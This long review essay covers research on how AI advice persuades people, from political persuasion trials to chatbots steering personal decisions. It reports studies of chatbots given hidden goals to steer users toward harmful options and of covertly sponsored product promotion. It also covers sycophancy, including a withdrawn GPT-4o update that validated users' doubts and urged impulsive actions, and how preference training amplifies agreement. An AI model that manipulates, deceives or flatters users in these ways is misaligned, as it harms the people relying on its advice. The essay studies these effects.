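The clearest evidence that an AI's explanations persuade people more than its verdict alone comes from factual claims. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 Americans rated either news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labeled the statement true or false, and participants could revise their answer. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

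A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. The verdict therefore accounted for about 70% of the combined effect. Deceptive explanations also increased people's doubts about true headlines.

The quality of the reasoning made some difference too. Some of the explanations were logically invalid, meaning the verdict would not follow from them even if they were true. Participants believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the supporting explanation was invalid, which suggests some of them were following the argument. For true headlines, the researchers found no reliable effect of invalidity.

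The two experiments differ in what the reasons gave the reader, which may explain why Danry and colleagues seem to contradict Landes and colleagues. One false headline was that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of reproductive health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". GPT-3 called it true and, as its explanation, described a nationwide bus tour by the organisation. A reader who knows nothing about the matter will take the tour as new evidence. In the laptop dilemma, by contrast, the reader already has every relevant fact. Reasons may therefore persuade mainly by supplying information, which would fit the role of factual claims in political persuasion.

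Length is another possible explanation. Danry and colleagues compared a three-word verdict with a verdict plus a sentence or two, whereas Landes and colleagues matched the length of their texts. Some of the additional effect could therefore come from the longer text looking more thorough.

Other research also suggests that explanations can make advice look competent without helping people judge it. According to a review of earlier work in *Is That Clear?* (2026), explanations can make people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong, without improving how well the person and AI perform together. They can also make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which people could consult evidence before deciding whether to accept an AI's verdict. They agreed with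 the AI 64% of the time when they did not use the evidence and 50% when they did. Participants who did not use the evidence said they relied on the AI's explanation more often than on anything else, including their own knowledge. Participants chose whether to look at the evidence, so they may have skipped it when the AI's answer already seemed right.

People sometimes cite a comparison between GPT-4 and a newspaper ethicist as evidence that AI reasoning is convincing. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) took 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column, and had GPT-4 answer them in his style. People who saw both answers without knowing their source preferred GPT-4's in 57% of choices. Online participants preferred GPT-4's answers most often, at 59.6%. The preferences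 of MBA students and of a panel of academics and clergy were close enough to an even split that they could be due to chance.

In a second experiment with 642 people, participants who had not yet seen any advice favoured AI in only 27.4% of choices. The share was 46.8% among those who read both answers with the sources named, and 53.7% among those who read them with the sources hidden. Reading the advice may have made people favour AI more, but the groups also answered different questions. Participants who had seen no advice said whose advice they would prefer, while the others said which answer was more useful.

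Meincke and colleagues measured which answers people preferred, not whether anyone changed their mind about a dilemma. They also did not test answers without reasons, and they acknowledge that they could not separate the quality of the advice from the quality of the writing. In four of the dilemmas, participants who saw the AI's answer favoured the AI less than participants who did not. In those cases Appiah gave a clear directive and GPT-4 was more abstract, which suggests that readers also value a definite verdict.

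Appiah attributed GPT-4's success to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average", according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine. If he is right, readers may have liked GPT-4's answers partly because they already agreed with them.

### From dilemmas and headlines to one's own life

Most of these experiments concern other people's problems. Participants either have all the relevant facts, as in the trolley and laptop dilemmas, or have no access to them, as with the headlines. When people ask a chatbot about their own lives, each side has some of the facts. The employee knows their own circumstances, including those they have not told the chatbot, while the chatbot can draw on general knowledge about share options, notice periods and how often start-ups fail.

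The difference between the laptop and headline results suggests that a reason's effect depends on whether the person already knew it. If the chatbot tells the employee that a dull job is a reason to leave, it repeats what they told it and should persuade them little more than the bare recommendation would. If it explains that their stake in the start-up shrinks each time the company issues new shares, it may tell them something new, which could change their mind on its merits. This is an inference from experiments on other subjects, none of which tested it on a decision the participant was actually facing.

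The same divide should affect which mistakes the employee catches. They will notice at once if the chatbot gets their savings wrong or assumes that their partner is happy to move, but they may not notice a false claim about how the tax authorities treat share options. Feeling well informed may not help with such claims. In Danry and colleagues' experiment, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Scoring higher on a test of resisting one's first intuitive answer did not detectably protect people either.

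The elaboration likelihood model gives some reason to expect people to think more carefully about their own lives than about the dilemmas in experiments, because people are more motivated to think about a message when it affects them. An employee deciding whether to resign has far more at stake than an online volunteer considering a dilemma about a stranger's laptop. If so, the dilemma experiments underestimate how much reasons matter in people's own decisions.

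Real decisions strengthen the wish for relief, since someone who has lost sleep over a job offer for a month has more to escape from than someone reading about a hypothetical trolley problem. The reasons people give for asking chatbots personal questions also have little to do with the quality of the arguments. When Cheng and colleagues asked, 81% said that AI is available when they need it, 65% that it is faster or easier than asking a person, and 58% that it feels less judgmental. In their experiment with 520 people, those who used the AI as an oracle, asking it for a verdict, shifted more on their decisions afterwards. This is consistent with people deferring to the AI, but those who ask for a verdict may also be less settled to begin with.

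The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues is relevant because its participants knew best how much they needed the money and cared about the charity. The chatbot and the human advisers suggested similar sums, but the chatbot's odds of justifying its recommendation were about ten times those of the human advisers. Donations did not differ between the two, which suggests that reasons added little to the recommendations' influence.

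This is only an approximate test, because the researchers did not assign the reasons at random. The chatbot also shared more facts about the charity and affirmed more of what participants said they wanted to do. Many conversations, particularly those with human advisers, included no suggested sum. Still, the result agrees with the dilemma experiments.

Reasons can also affect whom people ask for advice, before any persuasion takes place. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, participants considered dilemmas such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. They preferred advisers who shared their reasons but recommended the other option, though this preference weakened when they considered using the same advisers for new tasks. When the adviser would act on their behalf, participants chose no adviser in 38% of choices, compared with 12% when they would only consult the adviser. People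 may therefore choose a chatbot because its reasoning sounds like their own, and then follow its recommendation without examining its reasoning in that case.

A direct experiment would recruit people facing a real choice and randomly give them either an AI's recommendation alone or the same recommendation with reasons. Some of the reasons should be ones they could not have come up with themselves. A few days later, the researchers could reveal that one of the AI's main figures was wrong and see who moved back towards their first opinion.

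## Does AI's power to persuade on politics carry over to personal choices?

Researchers have tested AI persuasion on politics with far more people than on life choices. The political experiments show how much a chatbot can change people's views when it is instructed to persuade them. The employee's chatbot has no such instructions, so the results may not apply to the start-up offer.

### What the political experiments found

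The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, 2025). About 77,000 UK adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 LLMs instructed to argue for a set position, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

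A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok-3. Conversation was more persuasive than text alone: a 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers 6.1 points, about three fewer than talking to the model did. The researchers also measured what makes a chatbot more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
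| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A reward model that picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method (commercial models) | 0.6 |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | 0.4 |

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pre-training. The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o is larger than the gain the researchers predict from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The researchers' own reward model predicted how much a reply would change someone's mind, whereas the similar models used in preference training predict how highly people would rate a reply. At each turn, the LLM produced at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one the reward model scored highest.

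The model was most persuasive when prompted to provide facts and evidence. Across prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. The model was less persuasive when prompted to use some psychological techniques, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, than when simply told to be as persuasive as it could.

The models became less accurate when they made more factual claims. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. But the false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, because when the researchers told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Combining the most effective methods would move opinions by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points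 among people who initially disagreed, but about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate.

AI can also beat skilled human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions.

Opinions about candidates are harder to move than opinions on less partisan questions. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, had people talk to a chatbot that supported a leading candidate in an American, Canadian or Polish election. Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, report that the American experiment had more than 2,000 participants. After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her. The effect fell by more than half when the chatbots could not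 use facts and evidence, according to the psychology news site PsyPost. Support for legalising psychedelic drugs in Massachusetts, a less partisan question, rose by nearly 15 points among sceptics.

In earlier research, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories (*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, 2024). Later trials had similar results. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a review of nine trials in which belief fell by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. It also cites another experiment in which the conversations weakened belief even when people thought the AI was human.

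### What happens in ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot to test persuasion in ordinary use, and gave 3,160 registered voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Another group used a normal version and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

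The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Covert persuasion failed partly because four in ten users never saw basic income mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage conversations about the economy. Users who did see an argument still shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 when the persuasion was open.

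### How asking for advice differs

Users themselves raise their life choices with chatbots, which gives AI far more opportunities to influence those choices than to influence votes. Requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. An internal OpenAI document puts life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations.

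A conversation about a personal choice could influence someone more or less than one about politics. People who ask for advice may be undecided and want an answer. But Velez and colleagues point out that people who bring up politics tend to be the most engaged and the hardest to persuade. An employee who has thought about a job offer for weeks may be just as hard to persuade.

Ordinary AI advice should be much less influential because the model hasn't been told to persuade. Consistent with this, Maier and colleagues found that AI advice left donations unchanged. Preference training may also discourage open persuasion. When Velez and colleagues used a reward model to score covert and openly persuasive replies to the same messages, the covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher.

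However, a chatbot can favour one side without campaigning for it. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation about basic income, although the comparison is rough because the topics differ. This test is closer to the employee's situation than either of the other results, because the user knowingly discusses a subject with a chatbot that leans one way without saying so.

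People who ask for personal advice also have less reason to be suspicious. Participants in the voter experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) found that ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. An employee who assumes the chatbot has no stake in the start-up might therefore be easier to influence than a voter hearing an equally one-sided case.

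The gap between the results for Harris and for psychedelics suggests that persuasion also depends on how firmly people hold their views. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) cites earlier research in which personalised messages changed weak and moderate opinions but not those tied to strong personal feelings. Many people have no firm view on which pension fund to choose, and the South Korean pension experiment found substantial influence. Someone deciding whether to leave a partner of twenty years is likely to have much stronger feelings, which should reduce the effect.

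Facts do less to settle a life choice than to settle whether a conspiracy theory is true. The employee can find out when the start-up's money will run out, but they can't look up how much salary is worth giving up to escape boredom. If AI persuades mainly by supplying facts, it should have less influence on the part of a decision that depends on values. In the dilemma experiments, where people already had the relevant facts, advice was about as persuasive with reasons as without them.

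AI could have more influence on the factual part of a personal choice than it has in politics, because the employee has probably heard many arguments about immigration but few about share options.

Most experiments on political persuasion measure attitudes, but a life choice ends in an action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured both in 14,779 UK adults. Chatbots tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Participants in the first study also donated an average of 8p more from a small bonus to the organisation behind the petition.

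The methods that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the second study, the information prompt was among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at getting people to sign. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 points for getting people to plan how they would act. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mainly among people who already supported it.

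Signing a petition takes only a name and an email address, while resigning means giving up a salary, so a chatbot should have less effect on a decision to resign. But the petition results also suggest that a chatbot could lead an employee to resign without changing their opinion of the job, because someone who already wants to leave may only need to be persuaded to act.

### Hidden goals in purchases and personal problems

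*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest direct test of AI manipulation in personal decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 people to one of three chatbots, all based on GPT-4o. The neutral chatbot was instructed to help the user. The second had a hidden goal of earning points, with 100 for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. The third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics, such as charm, guilt and false urgency.

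Participants faced either financial decisions (choosing a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop) or emotional ones (how to handle low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work). Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. A harmful product, for example, might have a low initial price but require a subscription that eventually exceeded the user's budget. A harmful response to an emotional problem might be to avoid it or blame oneself. Participants rated all four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

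| Change after the conversation | Neutral | Hidden goal | Hidden goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Financial: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The abstract gives different figures for harmful financial switches, 35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal. Using these figures would reduce the difference from about 33 percentage points to 26.5, which is still large.

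Adding the list of tactics did not detectably increase harmful switches. Few participants noticed anything wrong. 13% of those who discussed financial decisions with the second chatbot and 8% of those who discussed emotional ones mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked. Most still described the chatbot as helpful.

These percentages probably overstate how easily a chatbot could mislead people about their own lives. Participants imagined being a user whose question the researchers had written. They had no money or friendship to lose, and the products had no brand names they could look up. Someone with a real friend would know things about the friendship that could expose bad advice. But the researchers excluded people with physical or mental health conditions, who may be more vulnerable.

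The researchers also designed the scenarios to have an option they considered best. The trial shows that a chatbot can lead people away from that option, but the employee's choice may have no best option.

The neutral chatbot is more like the one the employee used. People who talked to it about financial decisions switched to harmful options almost as often as to the best one. Sabour and colleagues suggest that biases in the model could have contributed. Some participants may also have changed their ratings because they had spent longer thinking about the options.

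### Money, health and shopping

Google DeepMind has since run much larger experiments, testing Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious supplements for a problem such as poor sleep.

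The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. In one version they told it not to deceive people or invent information, and in another they told it to use manipulative tactics, an approach Google DeepMind (2026) describes as simulating misuse. The control group read one-sided information cards, so the experiments measure the AI's effect compared with one-sided reading rather than balanced information.

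Among people who initially preferred the other side, these shares switched:

| Subject | One-sided cards | AI with a hidden goal | AI also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The AI was most effective on finance. On health, it did no better than the cards when it lacked the manipulative instructions. So even within personal choices, results on one topic do not predict results on another. However, the researchers also tested the topics differently, presenting the health cards as reviews from a focus group, which may have been especially convincing. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health, possibly because its safety training made it stick closely to its instructions.

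The effects on behaviour were smaller. After the financial task, participants could stake a real bonus on their chosen strategy. About 60% to 62% of those who had talked to the AI did so, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. In the health experiments, the AI changed some people's stated preferences, but about one in ten people in each group gave up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement, with no reliable difference between the groups.

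Manipulative tactics added little persuasive effect in most of the comparisons, as in the trial by Sabour and colleagues. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal, but the two versions changed the minds of similar numbers of people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, although the model may have used them more on people who were already resisting.

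Shopping experiments test a personal choice with a real product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), every chatbot that promoted sponsored products shifted people's choices towards them. The persuasion rate was 55.5% for a chatbot that promoted products openly and 40.7% for one told to hide its intent. As with basic income, the chatbot was less persuasive when it was subtle. But unlike in the basic income experiment, people had come to discuss what the chatbot was promoting, and even the subtle version had a substantial effect.

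### Which findings apply to personal choices

The political finding most likely to apply to personal choices is that a chatbot arguing for one side can change people's minds on subjects they know little about. The financial results from Sabour and colleagues and from Google DeepMind both support this. One explanation, from the political experiments, is that the AI gives people facts they did not have.

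The size of the political effects does not carry over to ordinary advice, because the chatbots in those experiments were set up to persuade. The results are more relevant when a company profits from a user's decision and sets up its chatbot to influence it. For example, a recruitment firm that earns a fee when people change jobs could tell its chatbot to encourage resignations. An employee who asked it about leaving their job would then be talking to a chatbot much like the ones with hidden goals. The failure of covert persuasion on basic income offers little reassurance here, because it was partly due to how rarely people discussed the policy, whereas the employee would have raised the subject themselves.

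The small effect of personalisation may not carry over either. In the political experiments, personal details could help a model choose its arguments, but it had to defend the same position whatever those details were. In a life choice, personal details can determine which option is better. If the employee mentions a sick parent who depends on their health insurance, a good adviser might change the recommendation. Personal details made only a small difference in the UK advice trial, but that trial counted how many people followed the advice they received, whatever it was, so it could not show how often personal details changed the advice.

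## What happens when the AI argues for what the user already wants?

In most of the political experiments, researchers told the chatbot which side to take. Nobody has assigned a side to the employee's chatbot, so it may argue for what the employee already wants. Suppose the employee writes, "I'm so bored here, and I think I'm finally ready to go." The chatbot answers that this takes courage, that boredom often means someone has outgrown a job, and that eight months of savings is a solid cushion, but it gives no reasons to stay.

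Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. The chatbot's reply may not be sycophantic, because leaving could be the right choice. The employee could check by opening a new chat and writing as someone who has decided to stay. If the chatbot praises that plan just as warmly, its agreement is weak evidence that leaving is the right choice.

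### How preference training can reward agreement

In preference training, if raters slightly favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model scores agreement higher. Training the chatbot towards high scores can then make it agree more often.

There is some evidence that the data used to train AI models favours answers that agree with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analysed comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train helpful models, and found that matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But people also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

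Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out mathematically how a bias like this spreads. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard form of preference training.) Reward models often use the Bradley-Terry formula, which converts the gap between two answers' scores into the chance that a rater prefers one of them:

chance of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^-(score of A - score of B))

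Say raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time. The formula fits this with a score gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In an idealised version of the next stage, training changes the probability of each answer like this:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

Here β is how strongly the training favors high scores over staying close to the original model. If the chatbot originally agreed half the time and agreeing answers all score 0.41 higher, it will agree 60% of the time when β is 1 and 88% when β is 5. These numbers are made up, but they show how a mild preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the chatbot.

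The effect is largest when the original model had a substantial chance of either agreeing or disagreeing. A model that agreed 1% of the time would agree only about 7% of the time when β is 5. Pre-training gives a model plenty of arguments both for leaving a safe job and for staying, so the effect could be large for a question like the employee's.

The scores also depend on how strongly raters prefer an answer. Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the votes in nine comparisons but only 1% in a tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. Shapira and colleagues' measure of bias averages the log-odds across all ten, so it would show a slight bias against agreement.

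Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set of candidates increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the others, so the same training method can also make a model more willing to correct people.

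These questions had right answers, and raters may be less likely to penalise agreement when nobody can check the answer. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because it can feel kinder or because they may share the user's mistaken belief. They therefore suspect that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own questions, but they did not test this. An employee giving a thumbs-up to praise for their own plan would be an example.

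*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a more recent analysis of three datasets, found only a weak and uneven bias toward validation in the preference data itself. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Amplification could still make a small bias noticeable, but these data do not support the claim that people simply teach chatbots to flatter them.

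### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

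The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In some cases, the chatbot's memory of a user made the problem worse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

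Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But it did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. OpenAI gave the users' feedback more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model. None of the pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI has since said that it is adding tests that do, and that it will block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even if user trials go well.

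The episode suggests that user approval is a poor safeguard against sycophancy, since trial users liked a model that OpenAI withdrew within days. It does not prove that the thumbs-up signal caused the sycophancy, because OpenAI had made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

### Why the usual measure misses confirmation

The weight of advice is undefined when the advice matches a person's first opinion. An employee who is 80% inclined to quit might read a reply equivalent to 80% and end up at 95%. The formula would then divide the 15-point shift by zero. If the reply were equivalent to 82%, the result would be 15/2, or 7.5, which makes little sense as a share of the distance between the first opinion and the advice.

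The employee might also stay at 80% but become more certain of that view, or stop hesitating and resign the same evening. To detect these effects, researchers have to measure certainty and readiness to act directly, and compare people the AI agreed with to people who got a neutral response.

Someone's agreement can be a good reason to become more certain. Say the employee thinks the start-up has a 60% chance of surviving for two years. If an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time also expects it to survive, the employee should raise that estimate to about 78%. But if the chatbot would have agreed with either forecast, its agreement is not evidence and the estimate should stay at 60%. An employee who mistakes the chatbot for an independent adviser would be overconfident by about 18 percentage points.

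*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) similarly treats the problem as one of how the AI samples the information it gives people. It cites 2025 tests of seven model families in which users stated a wrong belief, for example by writing "I believe the answer is X". The models agreed 63.7% of the time on average.

### What affirmation does in real conflicts

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how this affects people. Myra Cheng also led the study of oracle use.

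In a preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report testing 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, including GPT-5, between March and August 2025. On everyday advice questions, humans affirmed what the person had done or planned to do in 39% of cases, and the models did so far more often. The models also sided with the user in 51% of Reddit posts where the community had judged the user to be in the wrong. They affirmed 47% of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

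The paper's headline figure is that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans". This appears to be the average of the results for the three sets of questions (48, 51 and 47), which would make it a difference in percentage points. The rates exclude replies that neither clearly affirmed nor rejected the user's action. For a typical model, 885 of the 3,027 advice questions remained after this exclusion. The preprint reports the same pattern when the researchers counted the excluded replies in different ways.

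The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being a person whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that either took that person's side or did not. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the participant's actions as either reasonable and justified or unreasonable and unjustified.

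| Affirming reply compared with disapproving reply | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

For the real conflicts, these percentages correspond to about 1 point and half a point on a 7-point scale. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. Half of those who had read an affirming reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of those who had read a disapproving one.

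Participants preferred the chatbot that took their side. After discussing a real conflict, they trusted the affirming version's competence 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and were 13% more willing to use it again. Many called it objective or fair. In the experiment that varied the stated source, affirmation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not protect them from its influence.

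The affirming replies mentioned the other person less often, which may explain why people who read them were less willing to make amends. A sycophantic reply about the start-up could similarly leave out a partner who depends on the employee's salary.

The experiments had no neutral group, so the figures show only the gap between a chatbot that took the participant's side and one that condemned them. A one-point gap in certainty could come entirely from the affirming version raising it, or half from that and half from the disapproving version lowering it. Cheng and colleagues explain that people often took attempts at neutral replies as agreement. The real conflicts were also past and fairly minor, and the researchers asked about intentions but didn't check who later apologised.

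### Is Reddit a fair comparison?

Maier and colleagues object that the human advice in the *Science* paper came overwhelmingly from Reddit, where arguing is the norm. People who enjoy judging strangers online may be harsher than most advisers. On the posts about conflicts, the human rate of affirmation was also zero by design, because the researchers chose posts where the community had sided against the author. Cheng and colleagues found similar results using judgments from paid online participants, which somewhat weakens the objection. But those participants were also judging strangers, and did not have to talk to them.

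Advice can also differ from Reddit users' advice without being worse. *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) used 50 requests for help from a Reddit forum about self-discipline. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, compared the top human replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without being told which were which. They preferred both models' replies to the highest-rated human reply, and by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. But people who want more self-discipline may benefit from encouragement more than people who have wronged a friend.

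The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues offers a fairer comparison than the one with Reddit, because the chatbot and the human advisers had similar instructions and each talked to one person about the same decision. The researchers used the method from the *Science* paper and still found a difference, with 87% of AI advisers explicitly or implicitly affirming what the participant wanted to do, compared with 47% of human advisers.

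The human advisers challenged the participant in only 3% of conversations, though, and the AI never did. About half of the human advisers neither affirmed nor challenged the participant, compared with only 13% of the AI advisers. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words, which gave it more chances to affirm. And there was little to challenge, since keeping most of a lottery prize doesn't wrong anyone.

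Participants rated the AI as more sycophantic than the human advisers, but also as more trustworthy. People who found the advice more sycophantic also thought the adviser was less manipulative, whether it was an AI or a human. But participants' donations did not change, so we can't conclude from a high rate of affirmation alone that people behave differently.

### Three weeks with an affirming chatbot

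*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included the neutral chatbot that the *Science* experiments lacked. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about situations in which agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Because LLMs tend to agree with users by default, the researchers made the neutral version by running each reply through the model again to remove affirming language.

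People with the affirming chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and reported a stronger intention to act on its advice than people with the neutral or challenging versions. This supports the idea that confirmation makes people readier to act, although it may also be easier for people to plan to follow advice that asks them to do what they already wanted. People with the affirming chatbot were more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but no more certain than people with the neutral one, so the trial does not support the idea that confirmation makes people more certain than neutral advice does.

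In a separate study of single conversations, 391 people described a situation from their own lives to an affirming or a neutral chatbot. The affirming chatbot received higher ratings for providing certainty, meaning confidence and clarity about what to do next, but not for providing practical information. An employee could therefore feel clearer about quitting without having learned anything new about the start-up.

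Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether affirmation turns people against the other person in a conflict. Among 1,099 participants, one conversation with the affirming chatbot did not increase blame or reduce their ability to see the other side any more than one with the neutral chatbot. This suggests part of the gap in the *Science* experiments came from the disapproving chatbot making people doubt themselves. But the two teams asked different questions, and if people take neutral replies as agreement, the neutral chatbot may have strengthened their views too. Data from the group without a chatbot cannot show whether this happened, because its members did not answer the certainty questions that followed each conversation.

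The affirming chatbot did affect how people felt about others in their lives. In another experiment, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot and then thought about raising it with someone close to them. Those who used the affirming version expected that being understood would take more effort, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough. In the three-week trial, people with the affirming chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about as much time with others. People with the affirming chatbot were also almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from friends and family. These effects are small, but an employee who is thinking of quitting and no longer feels the need to talk to a friend may not hear the case for staying.

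When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the affirming one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version were more likely to say it was the most objective. If people rate answers in preference training for similar reasons, sycophantic answers will score well even when raters don't think the advice is better.

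### Agreement and requests for a verdict

An affirming chatbot might also encourage people to ask for more verdicts. In their study of oracle use, Cheng and colleagues reanalysed 95,405 messages from 1,015 people in the three-week trial. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% of those to the challenging one and 4.4% of those to the neutral one.

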